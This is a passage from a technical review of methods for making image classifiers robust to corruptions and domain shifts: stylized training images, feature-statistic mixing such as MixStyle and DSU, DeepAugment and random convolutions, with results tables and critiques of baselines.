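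Training on both stylized images and ordinary photographs mostly removes the weakness to blur that comes from training on stylized images alone. The corruption error for defocus blur is 74.7 for the standard network, 88.8 after training on stylized images alone and 69.6 after training on both. The photographs presumably keep the network from relying so heavily on brushstrokes and sharp outlines.

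Stylization also avoids the losses that noise training causes on low-frequency corruptions. Training on both sets lowers the corruption error from 66.1 to 64.7 on fog and from 71.4 to 66.4 on contrast. One likely reason is that AdaIN changes color and contrast across the whole image.

### Does shape bias cause the robustness?

Geirhos and colleagues argue that noise, rain and snow easily distort textures but leave shapes relatively intact, so a network that relies on shape should be robust. Their experiment can't establish this, because stylization makes texture useless as a cue and at the same time exposes the network to a huge variety of appearances.

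Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021), in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, separated the two. They worked with 20 ImageNet classes and a ResNet-18, and made several alternative training sets:

- **Edge maps** are outline drawings that an edge-detection network makes from the photographs. They keep shape and remove texture, without adding any style.
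- **Stylized edges** are edge maps repainted in the style of paintings.
- **Superpositions** average each photograph with its stylized edge map, pixel by pixel, so that the original texture remains partly visible.

Each network trained first on one of these sets, then on that set plus ordinary photographs. Another network trained first on edge maps, then on stylized and ordinary photographs. All of them reached about 87% clean accuracy, so unequal clean accuracy is not a problem when comparing them. The table shows their classifications of 100 cue-conflict images and their average accuracy on the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions. The shape bias is calculated from the cue-conflict classifications.

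| Training set | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias (%) | Corruption accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 11 | 39 | 22 | 64.7 |
| Stylized photographs | 34 | 2 | 94 | 77.6 |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 75 | 62.0 |
| Stylized edges | 55 | 6 | 90 | 71.8 |
| Edge maps, then stylized photographs | 62 | 5 | 93 | 71.6 |
| Superpositions | 22 | 13 | 63 | 79.0 |

Training on edge maps quadrupled the number of shape answers but lowered corruption accuracy by almost three points. Adding painted styles to the edge maps raised corruption accuracy by ten points. Training on the superpositions gave the best corruption accuracy but only 22 shape answers. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that the variety of styles causes the robustness and that the greater shape bias is a byproduct.

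Mummadi and colleagues rank the networks by the number of shape answers, which puts the network trained on edge maps above the one trained on stylized photographs. The stylized network comes first by the ratio that Geirhos and colleagues defined, which weakens the claim that the edge-map network was more shape-biased. A second test supports the claim, however. When Mummadi and colleagues cut images into a 4-by-4 grid and shuffled the pieces, accuracy fell to 28% for the edge-map network and 36% for the stylized one, so the edge-map network depended more on the overall arrangement.

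By either measure, relying less on texture and more on shape was not enough to make a network robust. The edge-map and superposition networks gave nearly the same number of texture answers, and the edge-map network had the higher shape bias, yet their corruption accuracies differed by 17 points.

In the second stage of training, however, Mummadi and colleagues gave edge maps and stylized edges only 1% of the weight of ordinary photographs, because a larger weight reduced clean accuracy, while stylized photographs had full weight. This difference could explain part of the gap between stylized edges and stylized photographs, but not why the edge-map network gained no robustness even though it kept its high shape bias.

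A control with DenseNet-121 isolates the effect of style more directly. Training on photographs averaged with plain edge maps gave 65.0% corruption accuracy, little better than the 62.7% from ordinary photographs. Using stylized edge maps instead gave 79.0%.

The results were similar with 200 classes. Training on stylized photographs raised corruption accuracy from 35.8% to 52.4%. Training on edge maps before the stylized photographs raised the number of shape answers from 273 to 337 out of 880, but lowered corruption accuracy to 47.7%.

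Mummadi and colleagues found that stylizing photographs with other photographs from the same dataset worked almost as well as stylizing them with paintings. They suggest that the best augmentations change an image's appearance strongly but keep it close to natural images. Edge maps meet neither condition, since they all have the same style and look nothing like photographs.

### Ordinary augmentation and texture bias

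Hermann and colleagues found that much of texture bias comes from standard training procedures. These usually crop each training image at random, down to as little as 8% of its area, and enlarge the crop. A small crop of a dog may show its fur but not its complete outline. Replacing random crops with center crops raised the shape bias of a ResNet-50 from 19.5% to 28.4% but lowered its clean accuracy from 76.6% to 70.7%.

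Simple distortions also raised the shape bias. Hermann and colleagues applied each one to half of the training images. Gaussian noise raised the bias to 30.7%, color distortion to 25.8% and blur to 25.2%. Using all three raised it to 36.1%, with a clean accuracy of 75.9%. Larger crops, more frequent distortion and longer training brought it to 62.2%, but clean accuracy fell to 71.1%.

Adding noise to training images can by itself make a network more shape-biased, and it is also known to improve accuracy on corrupted images. Disturbing the fine detail in the images may cause both changes, so a correlation between shape bias and robustness across augmentations is weak evidence that one causes the other.

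Hermann and colleagues tested mainly on sketches and stylized images instead of corruptions, but there too, accuracy stopped improving while shape bias kept rising. As shape bias rose from 48.7% to 62.2%, accuracy changed only from 30.9% to 30.5% on sketches and from 14.5% to 14.9% on Stylized-ImageNet.

Ordinary networks seem to contain shape information that they hardly use. Hermann and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of an ordinary ResNet-50, and it identified the shape class of cue-conflict images with 66.2% accuracy, compared with 6.25% for guessing.

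Mummadi and colleagues found something similar by retraining only the scale and shift that each normalization layer applies to its channels, leaving the convolutional filters as ordinary training had set them. Retraining on stylized images raised the number of shape answers from 63 to 130 out of 400. Retraining on Gaussian blur raised accuracy on blurred images from 43% to 77%, and retraining on speckle noise raised accuracy on images with that noise from 61% to 83%. Because each network was tested on the corruption it was trained on, these figures don't measure robustness to unforeseen corruptions. They do suggest that robust features were already present and needed more weight.

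Comparisons of shape bias also need to be repeated more than they usually are. *BiasBed* (Kalischek, Caye Daudt and colleagues, 2022) retested published methods for reducing style bias and checked the results for statistical significance. Training with some of these methods was unstable, and several produced no significant improvement.

### Lighter and more balanced variants

If style variety matters more than removing texture, a network can keep using texture. The superpositions allow this, and they matched or slightly exceeded stylized photographs on ResNet-18 with 20 classes, but were about two points worse on the smaller MobileNetV2. Shape-texture debiased training, a 2021 method that *Err on the Side of Texture* (2024) cites, has the related aim of stopping a network from favoring either cue.

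*Promoting Shape Bias in CNNs* tries to get the benefit without stylized images. The training program passes each image and a blurred copy through the first three convolutional layers and penalizes differences between the two outputs. This should favor features that survive blurring, and the hope is that these are shapes. Accuracy on CIFAR-10-C rose by two points on blur but fell by two on noise, which is why the overall gain mentioned earlier was so small. The paper suggests that the network may have lost useful high-frequency detail. But nearly all of the drop on noise came from impulse noise, where accuracy fell from 53.4% to 45.9%, while accuracy on the other three noise types barely changed.

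A second penalty in the same paper pulls together the features of images from the same class and pushes apart those of different classes. It raised clean accuracy from 84.8% to 86.2% and corruption accuracy from 68.3% to 69.1%. The paper leaves measuring shape bias to future work, so neither result is evidence that shape bias helps.

### Stylized synthetic images

The newest results come from *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (December 2025), which combines style transfer with synthetic training images from a diffusion model, a model that turns random noise into pictures. These pictures often have convincing shapes but slightly unnatural textures. The paper's hypothesis is that stylization replaces the flawed textures and preserves the good shapes.

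The program draws about half of the training images from a pool of one million synthetic ones. It stylizes some of the real and some of the synthetic images with AdaIN, using 1,000 paintings. Geirhos and colleagues stylized each photograph once before training, whereas this program applies new styles during training. It enlarges small images to 224 pixels before stylizing them and then shrinks them again. Stylization worked best at full strength for real images and at a strength drawn at random between 0.1 and 1 for synthetic ones.

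The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of a Wide ResNet-28-4 trained with different parts of this procedure. TinyImageNet is a set of small images from 200 ImageNet classes. TrivialAugment applies randomly chosen operations from the same list as AutoAugment.

| Training | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100-C | TinyImageNet | TinyImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 77.4 | 48.8 | 62.0 | 24.6 |
| Stylization | 78.9 | 62.3 | 64.2 | 34.8 |
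| Synthetic images | 80.3 | 52.0 | 73.4 | 33.7 |
| Stylization and synthetic images | 81.3 | 63.7 | 73.1 | 39.2 |
| TrivialAugment | 81.9 | 65.9 | 68.0 | 39.4 |
| TrivialAugment and stylization | 82.1 | 70.1 | 68.1 | 44.4 |
| All three | 82.4 | 71.6 | 73.1 | 48.0 |

Stylization improves corruption accuracy in every comparison. It also slightly raises clean accuracy when training uses no synthetic images, whereas on ImageNet, training on both sets lowered clean accuracy by 1.5 points.

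Combining stylization with synthetic images works, but their gains overlap. On TinyImageNet-C, stylization adds ten points to the baseline but only 5.5 points when the training set already includes synthetic images. The synthetic TinyImageNet images come from a generator for the full ImageNet, so some of their benefit may reflect information from outside TinyImageNet.

Stylized synthetic images are much less realistic by the usual measure, the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the average features of two image sets and how those features vary. Lower values mean the sets are more similar. For CIFAR-10, the distance rose from 2.5 without stylization to 52.0 when every synthetic image was stylized. Yet on CIFAR-100, clean accuracy and corruption accuracy peaked when 40% to 50% of the synthetic images were stylized, so realism appears to be a poor guide to how useful an image is for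 training.

Some common augmentations add to the full procedure and others interfere with it:

- Erasing random rectangles and adding patches of noise raised accuracy by 1.0 point on CIFAR-10-C and 2.2 points on CIFAR-100-C, but lowered it by 0.8 points on TinyImageNet-C.
- Noise inside the network made little difference, with gains of 0.4 points or less.
- Mixup and CutMix, which combine two images and their labels, lowered accuracy on all three sets, by 0.5, 2.5 and 2.7 points.
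- A consistency loss changed accuracy by +0.2, −0.8 and −2.9 points, even though it needs three versions of every image.

Applying both stylization and TrivialAugment to the same image worked better for real photographs, but for synthetic CIFAR images, applying only one of them to each image preserved clean accuracy better.

The paper reports accuracies of 93.54% on CIFAR-10-C, 74.9% on CIFAR-100-C and 50.86% on TinyImageNet-C after 600 epochs of training with the best combination for each dataset. The last figure is from the abstract, and the results table has 50.15%. NoisyMix, a strong earlier method that combines AugMix, image mixing, noise and a consistency loss, reached 92.8%, 72.8% and 41.3% with equally long training. The lead on the two CIFAR sets is small, especially since the paper reports the best of three runs for its own method. TrivialAugment also includes brightness and contrast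 changes, which overlap with the test corruptions.

The method also helped a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet. Its accuracy on TinyImageNet-C rose from 54.6% to 62.0%, and its clean accuracy did not fall. TrivialAugment with random erasing and noise reached 57.7% on TinyImageNet-C. There is no comparable result for the full ImageNet-C.

Stylizing images during training is slow. With the best settings, one epoch on CIFAR-100 took 48 seconds, compared with 18 seconds for the baseline and 38 for NoisyMix.

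## Randomizing style inside the network

AdaIN uses its encoder and decoder only to turn pictures into features and back. A classifier already computes feature channels, so a program can change their means and standard deviations partway through the network and pass the result to the next layer without producing a stylized picture. This adds almost no computation. In *Permuted AdaIN* (Nuriel, Benaim and Wolf, 2020), training a ResNet-50 on ImageNet took 108 hours both with and without the method.

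### Why channel statistics carry style

The reason is easiest to see in the first convolutional layer, which is linear. Suppose a change of lighting turns every pixel value $p$ into $cp + b$, with $c$ positive. A filter whose weights sum to $s$ gives $cr + bs$ wherever it gave $r$ before. The channel's mean and standard deviation change, but it still responds strongly and weakly in the same places. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation removes $b$ and $c$. Rescaling and shifting the result to a different standard deviation and mean then has the same effect as changing the lighting.

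A program can also change each channel by a different amount. Raising the deviation of a channel that responds to fine stripes makes those stripes more prominent wherever they occur, which is closer to changing the texture. The correspondence is only approximate in later layers, because the network is no longer linear.

The statistics of real images fit this account. In *Domain Generalization with MixStyle*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2021) plotted the channel statistics after the first block of a ResNet-18 for PACS, a collection of 9,991 images from seven classes in four domains: photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. The four domains formed clearly separate clusters. *Domain Generalization Using a Mixture of Multiple Latent Domains* (2019) had already used such statistics to sort images into domains without domain labels.

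Changing these statistics alters an image less than ordinary style transfer does. Nuriel and colleagues swapped them between two images inside an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input. Each output took on the other image's colors and general look but kept the original's fine detail, which ordinary style transfer also replaced.

### MixStyle

Zhou and colleagues' method, MixStyle, gives each training image a style between its own and that of another image:

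1. Switch the module on with probability 0.5 for each batch.
2. Shuffle the batch to give every image $x$ a partner $y$. If the domains are known, take the partner from a different one.
3. Compute the mean $\mu$ and deviation $\sigma$ of every channel, separately for each image.
4. Draw a weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 and interpolate the statistics:

$$\beta = \lambda\,\mu(x) + (1-\lambda)\,\mu(y), \qquad \gamma = \lambda\,\sigma(x) + (1-\lambda)\,\sigma(y).$$

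5. Normalize the features of $x$ and rescale them:

$$\hat{x} = \gamma\,\frac{x-\mu(x)}{\sigma(x)} + \beta .$$

The label of $x$ stays the same, and the module is off at test time.

Suppose a channel has mean 2 and standard deviation 1 in one image, and mean 6 and standard deviation 3 in its partner. With a weight of 0.75 on the first image, the new mean is $0.75 \times 2 + 0.25 \times 6 = 3$ and the new standard deviation is $0.75 \times 1 + 0.25 \times 3 = 1.5$. A feature value of 3 in the first image lies one standard deviation above the old mean, so it becomes $3 + 1.5 = 4.5$.

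A weight of 0.75 is unusual because Zhou and colleagues draw $\lambda$ from a Beta(0.1, 0.1) distribution, which puts more than 90% of the weight on one of the two images in about four draws out of five. MixStyle therefore usually either barely changes a style or almost completely replaces it. Zhou and colleagues argue that mixing works better than replacing because it creates more styles, but the difference in accuracy on PACS was small (82.8% against 82.1%, each uncertain by about half a point). Accuracy fell to 81.7% when they made intermediate weights more common, so intermediate styles are probably not the main source of the benefit.

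### Styles outside the batch

Interpolation can't produce a style more extreme than those of the two images. Because all channels share one $\lambda$, it also moves them all toward the same partner. Li, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty Modeling for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, remove both limits with a method called DSU (domain shifts with uncertainty). It adds Gaussian noise to the image's own statistics:

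$$\beta = \mu(x) + \epsilon_\mu \Sigma_\mu, \qquad \gamma = \sigma(x) + \epsilon_\sigma \Sigma_\sigma, \qquad \epsilon_\mu, \epsilon_\sigma \sim \mathcal{N}(0,1).$$

Here $\Sigma_\mu$ is the standard deviation of the channel's mean across the images in the batch, and $\Sigma_\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the channel's standard deviation across the same images. A channel whose mean and standard deviation vary more between images therefore gets larger changes.

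In a batch of just the two images above, the means 2 and 6 give $\Sigma_\mu = 2$, and the deviations 1 and 3 give $\Sigma_\sigma = 1$. If the draws for the first image are $\epsilon_\mu = -1.5$ and $\epsilon_\sigma = 0.5$, its new mean is $-1$ and its new deviation is 1.5. MixStyle could not produce that mean, because its mixtures all lie between 2 and 6. DSU gives this image a mean below 2 in half of all draws. However, the formula can also produce a negative deviation, which would turn the channel's strong positions into weak ones.

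The spread of the noise has to be realistic. On PACS, Li and colleagues measured 84.1% accuracy with DSU and 79.0% with ordinary training. Noise with a fixed standard deviation of 1 lowered accuracy to 76.9%, and the best fixed value, 0.1, gave 81.2%. Using the average spread for all channels gave 80.2%. Uniform noise between $-\Sigma$ and $\Sigma$ gave 81.9%, from which they concluded that the Gaussian's unlimited range helps. But this uniform noise has only 58% of the Gaussian's standard deviation, which may explain the difference.

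*Feature Stylization and Domain-aware Contrastive Learning for Domain Generalization* (2021) had sampled styles from Gaussians a year earlier. It enlarges the measured spread of styles and restyles only the low-frequency part of the features, to protect the structure in the high-frequency part.

### Other changes to the formula

*Test-Time Style Shifting* (2023) expresses MixStyle and DSU as one formula with different choices of $\beta$ and $\gamma$. Adversarial methods and Permuted AdaIN (pAdaIN), by Nuriel and colleagues, also fit this formula.

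| Method | New mean $\beta$ | New deviation $\gamma$ |
|---|---|---|
| pAdaIN | $\mu(y)$ | $\sigma(y)$ |
| MixStyle | between $\mu(x)$ and $\mu(y)$ | between $\sigma(x)$ and $\sigma(y)$ |
| DSU | $\mu(x)$ plus noise | $\sigma(x)$ plus noise |
| Adversarial | shifted to raise the loss | shifted to raise the loss |

pAdaIN replaces the statistics completely but rarely. It acts after every convolutional layer, each time with a probability of 1%. In a ResNet-50, with about 50 such layers, roughly 40% of batches undergo at least one swap. Drawing the statistics from a standard normal distribution instead of from another image lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-100 to 57.3%, compared with 76.1% for ordinary training.

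Adversarial methods use the gradient of the loss to find statistics that the classifier handles badly. They can also work with a single training domain, where there is no other domain to mix with. *Adversarial Style Augmentation for Domain Generalized Urban-Scene Segmentation* (2022), for example, reports state-of-the-art accuracy in that setting on PACS and on digits. But the hardest style isn't always useful. *Encoding Robustness to Image Style via Adversarial Feature Perturbations* (2020) warns of lower accuracy on ordinary test images, and *Randomized Adversarial Style Perturbations for Domain Generalization* (2023) mixes the perturbed features with unperturbed ones to preserve what the network has learned. *Adversarial Batch Representation Augmentation for Batch Correction in High-Content Cellular Screening* (2026), a study of cell images, adds that uncontrolled perturbations can easily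 make the features collapse.

Two channels can have the same mean and standard deviation but quite different values, for instance if one is skewed. *Exact Feature Distribution Matching for Arbitrary Style Transfer and Domain Generalization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) therefore changes more than $\beta$ and $\gamma$. The method sorts each channel's values in both images, then replaces the smallest value of $x$ with the smallest value of $y$, the next smallest with the next smallest, and so on.

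In an example from Zhang and colleagues, $x$ is (0, 0.1, 0, 0.2, 0.1) and $y$ is (0.1, 0, 0.4, 0.3, 0.5). AdaIN turns $x$ into (0.06, 0.31, 0.06, 0.56, 0.31), which has the mean and standard deviation of $y$ but none of its values. Sorting gives (0, 0.3, 0.1, 0.5, 0.4), which has exactly the values of $y$, arranged in the rank order of $x$. For training, they interpolate between the original and the matched values, as MixStyle does with its statistics, and report a significant improvement over MixStyle.

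### Results on unseen domains

Models are usually evaluated on PACS with leave-one-domain-out testing, which means training on three domains, testing on the fourth, repeating this for each domain and averaging the four accuracies. The table gives the results Li and colleagues list for a ResNet-18, in percent. MixStyle uses no domain labels in these results.

| Training | Art | Cartoon | Photo | Sketch | Average |
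|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.3 | 76.7 | 96.4 | 68.7 | 79.0 |
| pAdaIN | 81.7 | 76.6 | 96.3 | 75.1 | 82.5 |
| MixStyle | 82.3 | 79.0 | 96.3 | 73.8 | 82.8 |
| DSU | 83.6 | 79.6 | 95.8 | 77.6 | 84.1 |

Nearly all the gain comes from paintings and sketches. There is little to gain on photographs, probably because the network had already trained on ImageNet photographs. Mixup and CutMix scored lower on average than ordinary training.

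Domain labels help MixStyle a little. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, choosing partners from other domains raised its average accuracy from 82.8% to 83.7%. Mixing only within a domain still reached 80.4%, compared with 79.5% for ordinary training, so images within a domain also differ in style.

The gains are smaller when domains differ in more than style. On Office-Home, which has 65 classes of household and office objects, MixStyle raised average accuracy only from 64.7% to 65.5%. The gain came from clip art, where accuracy rose from 49.4% to 53.4%. DSU reached an average of 66.1%.

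### Which layers to randomize

Zhou and colleagues placed MixStyle after different blocks of a four-block ResNet. They also tested a ResNet-50 on person retrieval, which means finding the same person in images from other cameras.

| Blocks followed by MixStyle | PACS accuracy (%) | Person retrieval, mean average precision (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.5 | 19.3 |
| 1 | 80.1 | 22.6 |
| 1, 2 | 81.6 | 23.8 |
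| 1, 2, 3 | 82.8 | 22.0 |
| 2, 3 | 81.7 | 20.6 |
| 1, 4 | 76.3 | 11.1 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 75.6 | 10.2 |

Including the last block makes the network worse than no MixStyle at all. After that block, the network averages each channel over all positions and passes the averages to the classifier. The normalized features average to zero, so after MixStyle the classifier receives exactly $\beta$. Its class scores are a linear function of its input, which gives

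$$\text{scores}(\hat{x}) = \lambda\,\text{scores}(x) + (1-\lambda)\,\text{scores}(y).$$

The training label is still that of $x$ alone, so whenever $\lambda$ is small, the network learns to assign the label of $x$ to the features of $y$. If the seven PACS classes are about equally common, this affects roughly a fifth of the training examples. In early layers, the channel means carry much less information about the class, so using those of $y$ does little harm.

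Two other ablations seem to contradict this result. Li and colleagues found DSU most accurate when they used it throughout the network, including after the last block. Accuracy was 84.1% with all positions and 82.2% with only the earlier ones. On CIFAR-100, pAdaIN made almost no difference when swapping only in early blocks, but swapping in the last two raised accuracy from 76.1% to 78.1%.

This is probably due to how the methods choose their statistics. DSU centers its noise on the image's own mean, so on average the classifier still receives the right features. The noise is also independent between channels and partly cancels when the classifier sums hundreds of them, whereas MixStyle moves every channel toward the statistics of the same other image. pAdaIN can give the classifier entirely wrong features, but at each layer it does so in only one batch out of a hundred. Its ablation also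 measured accuracy on ordinary test images, not on a new style. Randomizing late layers thus seems harmful mainly when a method often borrows statistics from images of other classes.

### Results on corruptions

Both pAdaIN and DSU improve a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C and slightly raise its clean accuracy. The last four columns show how many points the corruption error fell, calculated from rounded figures.

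| Method | Clean accuracy (%) | mCE | Noise | Blur | Weather | Digital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pAdaIN | 77.1 → 77.7 | 76.7 → 72.8 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 3.0 | 6.5 |
| DSU | 76.2 → 76.6 | 76.2 → 73.4 | 4.3 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 4.0 |

These gains are modest compared with those from training on both stylized and ordinary photographs, which reached an mCE of 69.3 but lowered clean accuracy. Unlike noise training, neither method worsened performance on the fog or contrast corruptions.

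Part of pAdaIN's gain may come from its baseline. The starting mCE of 76.7 is the value that Hendrycks and Dietterich published for their ResNet-50. If Nuriel and colleagues copied it from that paper, their long 300-epoch training could explain some of the improvement.

Nuriel and colleagues say that pAdaIN helps least with noise, blur, pixelation and JPEG compression, which alter fine detail but preserve global statistics, but their ImageNet-C scores don't support this. The score on pixelation improved most, by 11 points, and the score on JPEG compression improved as much as the one on contrast. DSU also gained 11 points on pixelation, about a quarter of its total improvement. The explanation from Nuriel and colleagues fits their CIFAR-100-C results better. There, adding pAdaIN to AugMix cut a ResNeXt's error by seven points on fog but by only one on pixelation and JPEG compression.

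In that CIFAR-100-C experiment, average error fell from 34.4% to 31.6% on corrupted images and from 21.0% to 17.3% on clean ones, so the gap between them grew slightly, from 13.4 to 14.3 percentage points. DSU helped less when added to a strong method. Combined with Amplitude-Phase Recombination, which edits Fourier spectra, it lowered the ImageNet-C mCE from 65.0 to 64.1.

pAdaIN also doesn't suppress texture the way stylized images do. Nuriel and colleagues trained a linear classifier on each network's features to recognize surface textures. Its accuracy was highest at the swap rate that gave the best ImageNet accuracy, while shape bias didn't fall. For the network that Geirhos and colleagues had trained on stylized and ordinary images, texture accuracy fell from 89.2% to 88.7%. On ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings, pAdaIN raised accuracy from 24.5% to 26.0%.

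### The tuned-baseline objection

All these gains depend on how well the baseline was trained. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared plain training with eight domain-generalization methods on seven datasets. It tried 20 random hyperparameter settings for every method and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total. A well-tuned ResNet-50 with plain training reached 85.7% on PACS, against 84.5% for the best earlier result in the comparison. None of the eight methods beat plain training by more than one point on average.

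MixStyle, DSU and pAdaIN were not among the eight. With a ResNet-50, pAdaIN raised PACS accuracy from 83.3% to 85.4%, still slightly below the tuned baseline, though the comparison is rough because the training procedures differ. The tuned baseline also randomized style in a simple way, through random color changes and occasional grayscale images. The result therefore casts more doubt on the need to randomize style inside the network than on style randomization itself.

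How researchers choose settings can affect accuracy as much as the method does. Plain training on PACS scored 83.3% when Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose settings on a held-out training domain, 85.7% with validation images from all training domains, and 87.1% with images from the test domain. This 3.8-point range exceeds MixStyle's gain of 3.3 points. Li and colleagues used results on the PACS test domains to choose where to place DSU in the network, but even the worst placement beat their baseline by more than three points, so this choice can't explain most of the gain.

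In their experiment with batch size, reducing the batch from 64 images to 16 raised the accuracy of plain training from 79.0% to 81.0%, so the baseline had not been well tuned. But DSU also improved, from 84.1% to 84.9%, and kept most of its lead, which shrank from 5.1 to 3.9 points.

Later comparisons have mostly supported the objection. *On the Connection between Invariant Learning and Adversarial Training for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) gives updated PACS results of 85.5% accuracy for plain training and 86.2% for CORAL, which aligns feature statistics across domains instead of randomizing them. *ERM++* (2023) tuned plain training further and reports that the tuned version outperformed all recent methods on the same benchmark. Combining it with some of those methods also worked well, so a method can still be worth adding to a strong baseline.

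### Recent work and transformers

Style randomization is still used. A 2025 survey, *Domain Generalization for Semantic Segmentation*, calls AdaIN highly relevant and widely used for labeling every pixel of an image, and *PatchDSU* (2025) extends DSU to recognizing spoken keywords. *Multi-Source Collaborative Style Augmentation and Domain-Invariant Learning for Federated Domain Generalization* (2025) deals with domains whose images can't be mixed because they must stay on separate computers. It uses classifiers from the other domains to guide the search for new statistics.

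*Label-Decoupled Style Augmentation for Domain Generalization in Multi-Label Remote Sensing Scene Classification* (2026) criticizes MixStyle, DSU and exact matching for computing statistics over the whole feature map, as if each image had a single style. An aerial photograph can contain several surfaces that look quite different, so this method computes separate statistics for each class and mixes them only with statistics from the same class in another domain. This pairing should also reduce the risk of importing another class's features.

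In *Stylizing ViT*, Doerrich, Di Salvo and colleagues (2026) returned to restyling the images themselves, using a vision transformer to change the style of medical images while preserving anatomy. They reported a 17% improvement when they also restyled images at test time.

It is less clear whether changing channel statistics helps when the classifier is a transformer. *TFS-ViT* (Noori, Cheraghalikhani and colleagues, 2023) mixes the statistics of tokens, the features of individual image patches, between images from different domains, and reports state-of-the-art results on five benchmarks. *SETA* (2024) argues that changing style alone may not be enough because transformers depend less on texture, and that channel-level changes leave misleading local edges intact. It therefore perturbs edge features in individual tokens. The tuned-baseline objection applies here too, since *ERM++* improved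 on ordinary training by 15% on ViT-B, a common vision transformer, through better training alone.

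## Distorting images with perturbed networks

Changing channel statistics restyles an image only inside the classifier. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2020) introduced DeepAugment, which instead perturbs a separate network that outputs images, passes each photograph through it, and trains the classifier on the resulting pictures.

The method uses two image-to-image networks, CAE and EDSR. CAE is an autoencoder for image compression, which rebuilds each image from a compact code. EDSR is a super-resolution network, which sharpens and enlarges images. Random changes to the inner workings of these networks give the output images odd colors and textures but usually leave objects recognizable.

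### How DeepAugment makes its images

The program processes the dataset one image at a time:

1. Load the trained weights of CAE or EDSR. Pick a random subset of the available weight distortions, such as zeroing, negating or transposing the weights or convolving them with random filters, and apply it.
2. Before each image, reload the original weights and draw new weight distortions with a probability of 5%. Otherwise keep the current ones.
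3. Draw a list of distortions for the activations and apply them at different layers as the image passes through. They may flip or negate activations, for example, or put them through an extra nonlinear function.
4. Save the output with the image's original label.

One set of weight distortions therefore lasts for 20 images on average, while the activation distortions change with every image. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the 5% as arbitrary and did not tune the list of operations, which has nine entries for CAE and 17 for EDSR.

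The program runs once with each network before training to produce two distorted copies of ImageNet. The classifier then trains on both copies and the clean photographs. Each photograph has the same two distorted versions throughout training, whereas noise augmentation draws new noise every time. Distorting the images during training would be awkward, because a whole batch passed through one perturbed network would get the same distortion.

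### Results on ImageNet-C

The table gives the 2020 results for ResNet-50. The last four columns are mean corruption errors for each group, calculated from Hendrycks and colleagues' rounded figures.

| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | mCE | Noise | Blur | Weather | Digital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.1 | 76.7 | 82 | 81 | 69 | 78 |
| AugMix | 77.5 | 65.3 | 67 | 67 | 64 | 64 |
| DeepAugment, EDSR only | 76.5 | 64.0 | 56 | 73 | 63 | 64 |
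| DeepAugment, CAE only | 76.8 | 67.0 | 60 | 72 | 62 | 72 |
| DeepAugment | 76.7 | 60.4 | 49 | 68 | 58 | 63 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 75.8 | 53.6 | 45 | 56 | 55 | 56 |

DeepAugment lowers the mCE by 16.3 points and slightly raises clean accuracy. Its lead over AugMix comes mostly from the noise corruptions. On the other 12 corruptions, the mean corruption error is 63.2 for DeepAugment and 64.9 for AugMix. Hendrycks and colleagues say that neither method's operations overlap with the test corruptions. A perturbed network might still produce grainy images, which would help explain the large gain on noise.

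AugMix and DeepAugment work well together because they help with different corruptions. AugMix is better than DeepAugment on motion blur and zoom blur, and adding it to DeepAugment lowers the error on each by 15 points. Together, the two methods lower the mCE by 23.1 points, most of the 27.7 points their separate gains add up to. They raise ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C by about 19 percentage points.

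The combination also lowered the mCE of a much larger network, ResNeXt-101, from 66.7 to 44.5. Pretraining the same network on about a billion Instagram photographs gave an mCE of 51.7. DeepAugment also reduced errors on artistic renditions, but not on photographs of storefronts.

Each image-to-image network helps on its own, but their strengths differ. EDSR lowers the error on pixelation from 77 to 46, while CAE lowers it only to 63. CAE doesn't help with JPEG compression (78, compared with 77 for standard training), even though it is a compression network. CAE does slightly better than EDSR on blur and weather. Using both networks works better than using either alone, but it also means training on two distorted copies instead of one, so the ablation can't separate the effect of a second network from that of more distorted images.

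### Does the network need training?

Hendrycks and colleagues also tried a network with random weights, which they call Noise2Net. It consists of four residual blocks, each of which computes

$$\mathrm{Block}(x) = x + \varepsilon f_\Theta(x).$$

The function $f_\Theta$ is a small stack of convolutions with random weights $\Theta$, and $\varepsilon$ sets the strength of the distortion. The program draws new weights and a new $\varepsilon$ between 0.375 and 0.75 for every batch. It also changes the size and spacing of the filters every epoch.

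Noise2Net uses grouped convolutions to distort each image differently. It stacks a batch of $B$ images into one image with $3B$ color channels, divides the channels into $B$ groups, and applies different random filters to each group. A single pass distorts the whole batch, so Noise2Net can make new images throughout training.

The comparison with the trained networks uses ImageNet-R, which contains renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. The error was 63.9% with standard training, 57.8% with DeepAugment using EDSR and CAE, and 57.6% with Noise2Net alone. Using all three networks together gave 56.0%. On ordinary photographs of the same classes, the error was 7.9% with standard training and 7.2% with Noise2Net.

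These results suggest that a useful distortion doesn't require a trained network, probably because the term $x$ in each block carries the photograph through unchanged and the random part only has to disturb it. CAE has to rebuild the photograph from a code, which it could not do with random weights.

The comparison gave Noise2Net an advantage in variety, however, because Noise2Net makes new distortions for every batch, while EDSR and CAE supply one fixed copy each. Without ImageNet-C results, it is also unknown whether Noise2Net matches the trained networks' large gains on noise and pixelation.

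### Random convolutions

A single random layer can be enough to change an image's texture. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Robust and Generalizable Visual Representation Learning via Random Convolutions*, proposed RandConv, which works as follows:

1. Draw a filter size $k$ from 1, 3, 5 and 7.
2. Draw all the weights of a convolutional layer with three input and three output channels from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance $1/(3k^2)$.
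3. Apply the layer to the image and use the three output channels as a new color image.

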